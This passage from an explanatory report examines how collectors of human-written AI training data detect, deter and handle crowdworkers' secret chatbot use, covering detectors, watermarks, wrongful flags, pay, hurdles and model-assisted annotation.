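The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters and measured how well the score separated them from the rest, using AUC. This is the probability that a random honest worker scores higher than a random cheater, so guessing gives 0.5. When the cheaters copied from GPT-4, the method reached 0.85 on the preference data, while the best alternative reached 0.70. On the three kinds of toxicity label it reached 0.85 to 0.94, only 0.01 to 0.02 ahead of the best alternative. When the cheaters copied from GPT-3.5, an older statistical method did better on the preference data, with 0.96 against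 0.91. The researchers treated all the original workers as honest, though some may not have been.

The theory covers multiple-choice answers, not free text. In an experimental extension to peer reviews of scientific papers, the researchers used GPT-4 to turn each review into 19 scores for aspects such as novelty and clarity. They removed whatever a review's scores had in common with those of a model-written review, then compared what was left with other people's reviews. This worked better than comparing the reviews directly, but the theory's mathematical guarantees don't apply to it. To use the method, a demonstration project would need several people to answer each prompt and a list of points on which good answers should agree. The method better suits projects where several contractors rate the same chatbot answers.

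### Traces in a finished dataset or model

A developer can also look for chatbot text after collection, and a watermark would make this much easier. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a chatbot's developer adds to its output. In one common design, the software uses a rule based on the preceding text to split the vocabulary in half before each token, and makes the model favour one half. Someone who knows the rule can then count the favoured tokens. A person who doesn't know the rule will use them about half the time, and has about a one in 100 million chance of using 140 or more in a text of 200 tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that false positives are therefore improbable whatever a person's writing style. In a text of 20 tokens, however, a person would use 14 or more by chance about 6% of the time.

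A model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark, which Sander and colleagues call "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis on the same work, reports that the trace was detectable when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A model not trained on watermarked text would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of showing a trace that strong.

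The test works only if the chatbot's text was watermarked and the tester knows the watermarking rule. A developer could test for text from its own chatbot, but would need a competitor's help to test for text from the competitor's. A positive result shows that watermarked text got into the training data, but not which worker submitted it. A negative result doesn't rule out text from other chatbots. Sander and colleagues found that text without a watermark is hard to trace in realistic conditions.

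Developers can estimate how much of a dataset is model-written, without accusing anyone, by running a detector and correcting for its errors as described earlier. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers compare their results before and after removing suspect texts. Similarly, a developer could train one model on all the demonstrations and another on only the unflagged ones. If the two perform equally well, the flagged texts probably did little harm, at least to the qualities the developer measured.

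### Wrongful accusations

In the example with 1,000 texts, about 43 human-written texts were wrongly flagged. If each text pays one dollar and a rejection also costs the worker 50 dollars in future earnings, as in the earlier illustration, rejecting those 43 would cost honest writers about 2,200 dollars. Paying for all 163 flagged texts but leaving them out of the dataset would cost the collector 163 dollars. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the participants they suspected. On a long project, though, workers would soon learn that they earn as much for submitting a chatbot's answer as for writing their own.

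People who write a lot also have more chances to be wrongly flagged. If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.5% and its errors are independent, someone who writes 200 texts has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports the same effect among university applicants, where the false positive rate was higher per person than per essay. Blocking a worker after a single flag would therefore be a mistake on a large project. Repeated flags aren't conclusive either, because a detector may repeatedly misclassify the same person's style.

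In the best-known example, a 2023 study that also appears in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that it found a significant difference only in texts of under 300 words. Many demonstrations are shorter than that. There are also anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

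Newer evidence suggests the risk depends heavily on the detector. Park and colleagues also tested the non-native speakers' manuscripts after professional editing by native speakers. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The near-zero error rates that Desai and colleagues found are reassuring, but their paper doesn't report separate rates for non-native writers.

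Workers find it hard to contest a flag because a detector usually gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage. Karr and colleagues recommend treating the score as weak evidence and considering it alongside drafts, revision history and the writer's explanation. A keystroke log that shows a worker composing and revising the text could help clear them. Prolific tells researchers that signs of AI use may justify excluding a response from the analysis but don't justify rejecting it on their own.

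## Collection rules and hurdles that discourage shortcuts

Detection happens after the text is written, and most checks wrongly flag some honest writers. Collectors can also try to prevent shortcuts by forbidding them, making them more laborious, or giving people better reasons to write carefully. One large experiment has tested the first two approaches against chatbot use. The experiments on pay, screening and feedback predate ChatGPT, so they show what makes people work harder but not what makes them write the text themselves.

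### Requests and hurdles

The second part of *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* is an experiment on chatbot use. In July 2023, the researchers paid 720 Prolific workers £10 an hour to summarise a medical abstract. They randomly divided the workers into nine groups of about 80, and each group received a different combination of three kinds of request and three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot.

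A third of the workers received no request about chatbots. Another third received an indirect request for the "best human generated responses possible" and a summary in the worker's own words. The remaining third received a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring them. Within each third, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some used a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimates, from an earlier version of the paper, of the share of summaries written with a chatbot.

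| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either hurdle nearly halved the estimated share of chatbot-written summaries, but about one summary in six still seemed to come from a chatbot. Each figure has a margin of error of four to seven percentage points, so averages across a row or column are more reliable. On average, the direct request lowered the estimate by about six points, the image by eight and the block on pasting by seven. The indirect request lowered it by only two points, which could be due to chance.

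The indirect request may have failed because it never mentioned chatbots, so workers could read it as ordinary encouragement. The direct request combined a rule with a threat, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Workers who knew about earlier research on AI use in crowdwork used chatbots about as often as the others, but knowing about that research doesn't mean they expected to be caught.

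A ban may also make people less willing to admit using a chatbot. Among workers who faced no hurdle, 15.8% admitted it when they had not been asked to avoid chatbots, compared with 3.0% after the direct request. The classifier's estimate of chatbot use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The 3.0% is about two people, so the exact size of the drop in admissions is unreliable. Still, a collector who tests a ban by asking workers whether they obeyed it could easily overestimate its effect.

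Prolific now tells researchers that explicit instructions not to use AI cut its use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those figures come from the study's strict heuristics, which miss most people who used AI. Prolific's guidance also suggests that combining text shown as an image with a block on pasting nearly halved AI use, but no group in the experiment faced both hurdles.

### What these measures cost

The direct request cut the share of the abstract's keywords kept in summaries by 5.8%. The loss was similar among summaries labelled as human, so having fewer chatbot summaries doesn't fully explain it. The researchers suspect that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract, although nobody had forbidden it. If so, a rule against one shortcut can also discourage honest writers from using legitimate methods. A rule that says what writers may still copy or look up might avoid this.

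The hurdles had no significant effect on content, and they seem to have removed much of the reason for using a chatbot. Across the whole experiment, workers who admitted using AI took 21.9% less time than the others, the saving used in the earlier pay table. Among workers who faced a hurdle, the researchers found no statistically significant saving. In the table's calculation, a hurdle makes a shortcut take longer, so the collector needs to reject fewer texts to make it unprofitable.

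Blocking pasting also removes the collector's evidence of who pasted. In the first part of the study, which had no hurdles, a collector who quietly logged pasting and discarded every pasted summary would have kept 47% of the summaries, and the classifier flagged only 9% of those. A direct request and a block on pasting keep all the summaries, but about 16% of them may come from a chatbot.

Logging therefore produces cleaner data, but the collector pays for twice as many texts and throws away many honest ones. Logging also stops working once writers learn that pasted text is rejected and start retyping it instead.

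### Hurdles since 2023

During the experiment, a worker who saw the abstract as an image had to retype it or find other software to extract the text. ChatGPT began accepting images that September, so a worker can now upload a screenshot instead. Browser assistants can read a page without copying, and some can also type the answer. The researchers expected their estimates to become outdated quickly and advised collectors to adapt the hurdles as models improve. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current tools, so its results for images and pasting probably overstate how well these hurdles would work today.

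Even without these tools, hurdles suit summaries better than most demonstrations. At 80 words a minute, retyping a 400-word abstract takes five minutes, but retyping a ten-word prompt takes less than eight seconds, so showing such a short prompt as an image would hardly slow anyone down. At the same speed, blocking pasting adds two and a half minutes to a 200-word answer but only 15 seconds to a 20-word one. It also hinders honest writers who draft elsewhere or quote a source. Images of text exclude people who rely on screen readers unless the collector provides another version.

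Prolific now puts more weight in its guidance on the questions themselves. It recommends asking about a recent personal experience, such as the last time someone opened a social media app, or about material that participants have just seen in the study. It calls this the most effective measure but cites no test of it, and a chatbot can invent a personal experience. The advice is also hard to apply to most demonstration prompts, which call for general knowledge or a routine piece of writing. A collector could let writers propose prompts from their own jobs, which may require knowledge a chatbot lacks.

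Besides its check for chatbot use, Prolific offers a check for programs that complete a study by themselves, which it reports was 100% accurate in testing. The accuracy figures for both checks are Prolific's own, and its guidance doesn't describe the tests behind them. Prolific also warns that attention checks and CAPTCHAs do little to stop a person from using AI, although researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey had used both as precautions.

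### Whether higher pay buys better work

Collectors can also make careful work more rewarding. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to do more work but not better work. However, a quota scheme, which pays workers for reaching a target, produced better work for less pay than an equivalent piece rate.

Later experiments found that higher pay can improve quality. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to find spelling mistakes in an article where the researchers had inserted 20. Everyone was offered a base payment of 50 cents. Some workers were also promised an extra dollar whatever they did, and others an extra dollar if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. Including base pay, the conditional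 bonus cost 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

The researchers also told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. This suggests that people normally work harder than they have to because they aren't sure what the requester will accept. Ho and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model, in which a worker picks the quality $q$ that maximises

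$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the base payment, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost to the worker of producing that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. Suppose a worker thinks that checking an answer would raise its chance of acceptance from 90% to 98%, and considers the effort of checking worth 10 cents. At a dollar per text, the higher chance of payment is worth 8 cents, so the worker doesn't check. At two dollars it is worth 16 cents, so the worker does. If the worker expects to be paid either way, no increase in base pay makes checking worthwhile.

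This could explain why earlier studies found no effect of pay on quality. Ho and colleagues note that those studies used easy tasks or gave extra instructions, so workers may have felt sure of being paid. The proofreading experiment may also have found an effect because each person could do the task only once. In the earlier break-even calculation, pay didn't matter because a writer could spend the saved time on another text at the same rate, so higher pay raised both the reward for slow work and the earnings lost by it. A long project at a piece rate is closer to that case, so a raise may improve quality less there than it did in the proofreading task.

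Bonuses don't always help. In another proofreading experiment, a five-cent bonus made no difference, and a bonus that required workers to find every mistake others had found worked no better than no bonus. A one-dollar bonus had little or no effect on transcribing handwriting or speech. Workers who spent longer on those two tasks didn't produce better transcriptions, whereas each extra minute of proofreading was associated with finding 0.42 more mistakes. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at fixed pay to see whether people who spend more time do better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help.

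A quality bonus could encourage people to use chatbots. On Prolific, summaries labelled as model-written kept more keywords than those labelled as human, so a bonus for keeping keywords would have gone more often to chatbot users. A bonus can reward effort only if the collector can measure something that effort improves and a chatbot doesn't provide.

### Screening, training and feedback

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested several ways to get better writing from crowdworkers. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four groups, who wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. The first group only wrote questions. The second also explained in one to three sentences what reasoning each question required and what made it difficult.

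The other two groups first took a tutorial with quizzes and trial questions. At most 60% of those who completed it passed. Those who passed then wrote in three small rounds. After each round, the researchers sent feedback and kept the best 80% of the writers. In one group, three experts graded the work throughout. In the other, experts graded the first round and promoted the best fifth of writers to grade the later rounds. Only 20% of the 150 people who completed the tutorial reached the final round, which supplied the finished datasets.

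The researchers measured difficulty by how much better people did than a language model on questions whose answers all the human checkers agreed on. They also tested how often a model could pick the right answer without seeing the question, since the options can contain clues.

| Method | Cost per question | Lead of people over the model (percentage points) | Model's accuracy without the question |
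|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 7.0 | 69.9% |
| Writing and explaining | $2.00 | 5.5 | 57.9% |
| Training, mostly graded by crowdworkers | $5.00 | 9.7 | 57.7% |
| Training, graded by experts | $3.76 | 13.9 | 52.0% |

Expert grading did best on both measures. Its cost rises to $4.23 if the experts' time is included, but much of this is a one-time expense, because trained writers cost no more per question than untrained ones. The crowdworkers' grades were less useful, probably because they were inconsistent. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the experts scored 0.65 and the crowdworkers 0.33.

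Writing explanations gave people another chance to save effort. Of 100 explanations the researchers read, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial, such as saying that the question needed good knowledge. Collectors who ask for extra text as proof of care have to check that text too, and a chatbot can now write a different explanation for every question.

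The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of removing weaker writers. The harder questions also didn't clearly train better models. A model trained on the expert-graded questions did about as well on the other groups' questions as models trained on any other set, though the datasets, at about 1,500 questions per group, may have been too small to show a difference. Formulaic questions, such as "What is the main point of the passage?", made up 15% of the expert-graded set, compared with 3% for the group that only wrote. The expert-graded set's difficulty seems to have come from the answer options, so a rule against stock phrasing could have removed good questions.

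There is better evidence that feedback itself helps. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) had 105 people on Mechanical Turk write reviews of six products they owned. One group received no feedback, another judged its own reviews against a checklist, and the third received an expert's judgement of each review after writing the next one. The two groups with feedback could also revise their work. Both wrote better reviews than the first group and improved over time, although everyone received $1.50 regardless of quality.

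Self-assessment did as well overall as expert feedback, which is surprising because the explanations in Nangia and colleagues' experiment turned out so badly. One likely reason is that the reviewers had a concrete checklist, with items such as whether they had compared the product with others, while the question writers had to write an explanation from scratch. The expert's work took about 60 hours, so a good checklist may save a lot of time.

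Many collectors still screen workers by the share of their past tasks that requesters approved. This rate is convenient, but it is a weak measure of quality when requesters approve nearly everything. *Crowd Guilds*, a two-week field experiment with 300 Mechanical Turk workers, found that ratings by other workers predicted accuracy better than approval rates did. Peer grading can therefore be useful even if it is too inconsistent to replace experts.

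### Limits per writer and varied prompts

Limiting how much each person writes reduces the damage from shortcuts, though it doesn't stop them. It prevents chatbot users from supplying a growing share of the dataset just because they work faster, and it keeps one person's habits from dominating. But the collector needs more writers, which raises training costs. In Nangia and colleagues' experiment, each writer who completed the expert-graded training earned about $120 during it. At that rate, training enough people to write 10,000 texts would cost at least $2,400 (24 cents per text) with a limit of 500 texts each, or $12,000 ($1.20 per text) with a limit of 100.

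Varied prompts make templates less useful. If a writer gets ten requests in a row to explain something to a child, one opening will fit them all, but it won't fit a mixture of poems, letters and calculations. The evidence is indirect. Nangia and colleagues compared their questions with two older datasets whose makers had prescribed or encouraged particular kinds of reasoning, and found that the older questions were harder for models, but those datasets also used different kinds of passage. Prescribing a form too narrowly can also create a template, as the "How long" questions showed.

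### Rules behind open datasets

Dolly, OpenAssistant and the multilingual dataset Aya are unusually well documented. Their contributors were employees or volunteers, whereas No Robots, another open dataset, used hired writers. The first three projects therefore show how rules work when people have little to gain financially from a shortcut.

In Dolly's documentation, Databricks says it told employees not to use generative AI for the prompts or the answers. They also had to avoid other web sources, except Wikipedia for certain kinds of task. The documentation doesn't mention any check on whether they complied. Databricks kept the guidelines short so that more people would complete the tasks, and warns that this may have made the writing less consistent. It later removed entries whose answer was identical to the instruction. These could be mistakes in filling out the form, but a simple automatic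 check would have caught them during collection.

OpenAssistant relied more on contributors checking one another. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages. Volunteers earned points for completing tasks, but many of the points for an answer depended on how others later judged it, and they could lose points for spam. The software automatically removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and a "Trollboard" showed moderators the users with the most complaints and poor ratings. The researchers tried hard to prevent copied answers, but acknowledge that some users may have entered text automatically. Peer ratings can't easily prevent this, because a good chatbot answer may receive high marks.

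*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteers contributed 204,114 prompts and answers in 65 languages. At first, the project's public leaderboard rewarded quantity, with two points for an original contribution and up to three for rating and editing an existing one. Halfway through the project, the organisers added a quality score based on other contributors' ratings and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

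After the change, people contributed more answers, and the answers were markedly longer. No comparison group kept the old system, so other changes in the project may have helped cause both increases. Longer answers also weren't necessarily better. The correlation between an entry's length and its approval by other contributors was only 0.27, and a score that encourages length can reward padding.

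Aya also set no quota for each contributor. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and a single volunteer wrote all the Zulu entries. One person made 3,684 contributions in three languages by using part of a text as the prompt and the next part as the answer, with no instruction to continue the text. Singh and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding of the format, not to laziness. Reviewing this person's first 20 entries before accepting more could have corrected the problem early. A strict limit per person would have made the dataset much smaller in languages with only one or two volunteers.

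## Allowing model help openly or asking people for less writing

A collector can let writers use a chatbot instead of forbidding it, keep a record of what it wrote, and pay people for work that a model does badly. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* warns against treating every use of a model as cheating. It suggests researchers ask whether they need data that represents human behaviour, and whether the diversity of that data matters. Chatbots do the most harm when both answers are yes, and less when both are no, as they can be for a developer who only wants working code.

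Allowing model help openly may improve the text, as the better keyword scores of chatbot summaries suggest, and it lets collectors record which model wrote what. But that record is accurate only if writers disclose what they used. They have less reason to hide a chatbot when it is allowed, but may still hide it if they expect less pay for assisted text. A collector can avoid relying on their honesty by building the model into the writing page and saving each draft with the final answer.

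Welzel and Vincent had four students test an editor that works partly like this. The students pasted in any AI text they consulted, and a side panel showed how closely their own writing resembled it. One student tried to lower the similarity, while another concluded that they could rely on the AI more. Paid writers who see such a score might reword a draft just to look independent.

### Whether people improve a draft

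In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). They offered bonuses for quality and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT on the second task. That half finished about 11 minutes sooner than the others, who averaged 27 minutes, and received higher grades.

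People did little editing of ChatGPT's text, however. In the group with access, 33% said they had submitted its first answer unedited and 53% said they had edited it. Those who edited were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting, and spending longer didn't lead to better grades. Texts written with ChatGPT's help scored no higher than its raw output.

ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers, mainly by improving the weaker writers' work. The correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group with access. A collector who screens applicants for good writing therefore gains less from the screening if they all use the same chatbot. But these tasks called for fairly generic prose and didn't depend on precise facts, so people had little to correct. They should have more to do in demonstrations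 that need expert knowledge.

Experts can still miss mistakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary care physicians would correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical information service, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

Clinicians seem more selective in everyday practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of such drafts overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in hospital pilots, and that drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent. These clinicians were answering real patients and could write their own replies instead. A contractor with a tight time limit has less reason to discard a draft and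 write a new one.

The form of the help may matter too. In their main experiment, Welzel and Vincent showed people a complete AI answer for an analytical task and an outline for a creative one. They measured the share of distinct words that a person's text had in common with the AI's. The full answer raised this share from 0.104 to 0.128. The outline raised it from 0.082 to 0.087, an increase that could be due to chance. The kind of task changed along with the kind of help, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Neither form of help saved time.

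### Having a model write and people check

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used a model to write examples for natural language inference and had people revise and label them. They first trained a classifier for five passes on MultiNLI, a large human-written dataset, and picked the quarter of its examples on which the classifier's confidence in the right label varied most from pass to pass. Earlier research had found that such examples produce more robust models.

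For each of these, the researchers found four similar examples with the same label, which usually required the same kind of reasoning. They put all five in a prompt and had GPT-3 write more examples like them. In one original example, a 5% chance of no defect implied a 95% chance of a defect. GPT-3 produced a new pair in which 1% of seats were vacant and 99% were occupied.

GPT-3 wrote 372,404 examples in this way. The researchers removed obvious failures, such as hypotheses that repeated the premise, and then looked for examples that left the classifier undecided. For a new example $x$, they took the probability of each label $y$ after each training pass $e$ and calculated

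$$\sigma(x) = \max_y \; \mathrm{SD}_e\big(p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

An example's score is the largest standard deviation of any label's probability over the five passes. If the probability of "contradiction" was 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.23. If every label's probability stayed the same, the example scores zero. The researchers kept the highest-scoring half, with equal numbers for each intended label.

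Each of 118,724 examples then went to two crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. They could revise or discard the example, and they labeled it if they kept it. Generating the text cost $678, and the reviews cost about $28,500 at 12 cents each.

The final dataset has 107,885 examples, about a quarter as many as MultiNLI. A model trained on it did better than one trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside test sets. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on a set that penalises models for relying on shared words, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on one that people had written to fool models. The new model was about ten points less accurate on MultiNLI's own examples. The new dataset's labels were also harder to guess from the hypotheses alone. A classifier got 41.6% right, compared with 49.6% for a sample of MultiNLI of the same size.

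WANLI has artifacts of its own, some of which probably come from GPT-3. Words such as "second" and "was" correlate with particular labels for no obvious reason, and 46% of the places mentioned are in the United States, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

People contributed mostly through their labels. A third of the examples selected for review were supposed to be contradictions, but workers labeled only 15% of the examples that way, so GPT-3 had often failed to reproduce the intended relationship. Only 3.54% of the final examples contain a human revision. Workers revised more, but many of their edits simplified the examples and brought back familiar artifacts, so the researchers kept a revision only when both reviewers had made one. The researchers couldn't afford to test each step separately, so the gains may come more from choosing difficult examples than from who wrote them.

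An earlier experiment gave people text to edit, with disappointing results. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had professional annotators write hypotheses either in empty boxes or in boxes that already contained text. The supplied text was a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia, not a model's draft. Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt with either method, so editing saved no time.

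The researchers trained a model on 8,500 examples of each kind, then fine-tuned copies of it on eight other language tasks and averaged the scores.

| Starting text | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | Average score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Copy of the premise | 40.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar sentence | 45.1 | 70.3 |

The same model scored 67.3 without this training. Editing reduced the artifacts but made the data less useful for other tasks. The gap was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.7 points, when the researchers repeated the test with a different model. A dataset with fewer artifacts therefore isn't necessarily better for training. This is consistent with WANLI, which used far more examples, selected difficult ones and tested models on the task they were trained on.

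People can also write for themselves and ask a model for help when they want it. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) let Mechanical Turk workers request suggested questions about a Wikipedia passage, then approve, change or reject them. When the software offered its most probable suggestions, the median time per question fell from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds. A model trained on these questions did about as well on an ordinary test as one trained on questions written without help, but worse on three harder tests.

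Results were better when the researchers used an assistant trained on difficult questions, had it suggest answers too, and offered workers a bonus for stumping a question-answering program. The median time was 38.5 seconds, compared with 61.5 for workers with the same bonus but no assistant, and the score on one of the hard tests rose from 34.2 to 40.3. Across the study, workers requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they wrote some questions by themselves. Bartolo and colleagues don't report how much workers changed the suggestions they used.

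### Where fine-tuning answers come from now

Several recent technical reports describe fine-tuning data in which models wrote many or most of the answers. *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025) used open models as "annotators" and trained on millions of prompts with answers. It compared two of these annotators, from DeepSeek and OpenAI, and found little difference in the results. *Motif 3* (2026) took its data mainly from existing Nemotron datasets and added other collected and model-generated data. A developer who reuses datasets like this depends on other people's records of who wrote what.

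Developers put much of their effort into filtering. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers checked multi-step coding solutions by running them, which exposes broken programs whether a person or a model wrote them. They also sampled several answers to each request from their own strongest models and ranked the answers by comparing them in pairs.

People still do some of the work. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) mentions prompts written by people alongside instructions generated by stronger models. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), volunteers on the Apertus project labelled a representative sample of the data, and the developers used the labels to choose and calibrate an automatic classifier for the rest. A careless label in such a sample can affect decisions about many other examples.

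None of these reports appears to give the share of answers that people wrote, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose practice may differ. People still write ideal answers on at least some commercial projects, such as the one at Mercor. If developers can get routine answers from models, they will presumably pay people mainly to answer the questions that models get wrong. A contractor who secretly uses a chatbot on such a project may then supply the mistakes that the developer is paying to correct.

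### Shortcuts in judging

Asking people to judge answers, as Meta's developers considered doing more of for Llama 2, changes the best-paying shortcut from using a chatbot to choosing at random, which one contractor admitted doing. Suppose carefully comparing two long answers takes four minutes, pasting them into a chatbot takes one minute, and clicking at random takes five seconds. By the earlier piece-rate formula, random clicking pays better than careful work unless the collector rejects about 98% of the results, compared with 75% for the chatbot.

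Collectors can catch random clicking by including pairs with an obvious right answer. Someone who guesses on ten such pairs has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right, but someone who copies a good chatbot's answers will usually pass.

No study appears to have measured how often paid raters secretly consult a chatbot, but there is good evidence that people tend to adopt a model's suggestions when they see them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people on Prolific to label themes in community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 passages about health and vaccination. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When people saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page presented them. Telling people that the suggestions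 came from AI didn't prevent this.

The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. People who saw them did not fail more of the basic comprehension checks, so they may have understood the task and found the suggestions plausible. Themes like these can reasonably be read in several ways, and people might defer less to suggestions when one answer is clearly wrong.

Deference also distorts the usual measures of quality. All five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and with up to 38% when they saw suggestions, so a collector who relies on agreement between raters would think the work had improved. GPT-4 also seemed more accurate. On a 0-to-1 scale that accounts for both missed and wrong labels, it scored 0.47 against unaided human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

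Collectors can try to limit this by changing when and how people see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed a model's labels only after annotators had made their own first judgement, so the labels could still help them notice things they had overlooked. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), reviewers saw two conflicting model outputs instead of a single suggestion to accept or reject. The disagreement gives reviewers a reason to look more closely, but this doesn't help when both models make the same mistake, because the method treats agreement between models as a sign of quality.

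### Shortcuts in writing grading criteria

Some contractors write criteria for judging answers, as on the Mercor project. This is still writing, so they can copy, reuse a template or ask a chatbot. No published study appears to have measured how often they do. In the nearest evidence, from Nangia and colleagues, about half of question writers' explanations of what made their questions difficult were copies or near-copies.

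A careless criterion can do more damage than a careless demonstration if a developer uses it to grade many answers. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to "Why does bread rise?" and the developer trains it to favour those that meet a checklist. The criterion "The answer is clear and well organised" may fit all 16, including one that gives the wrong cause. "The answer explains that yeast produces gas" would separate good answers from bad ones. A collector can test a checklist by grading one good answer and one with a deliberate error. If both get full marks, then no matter who wrote the checklist, it needs more work.
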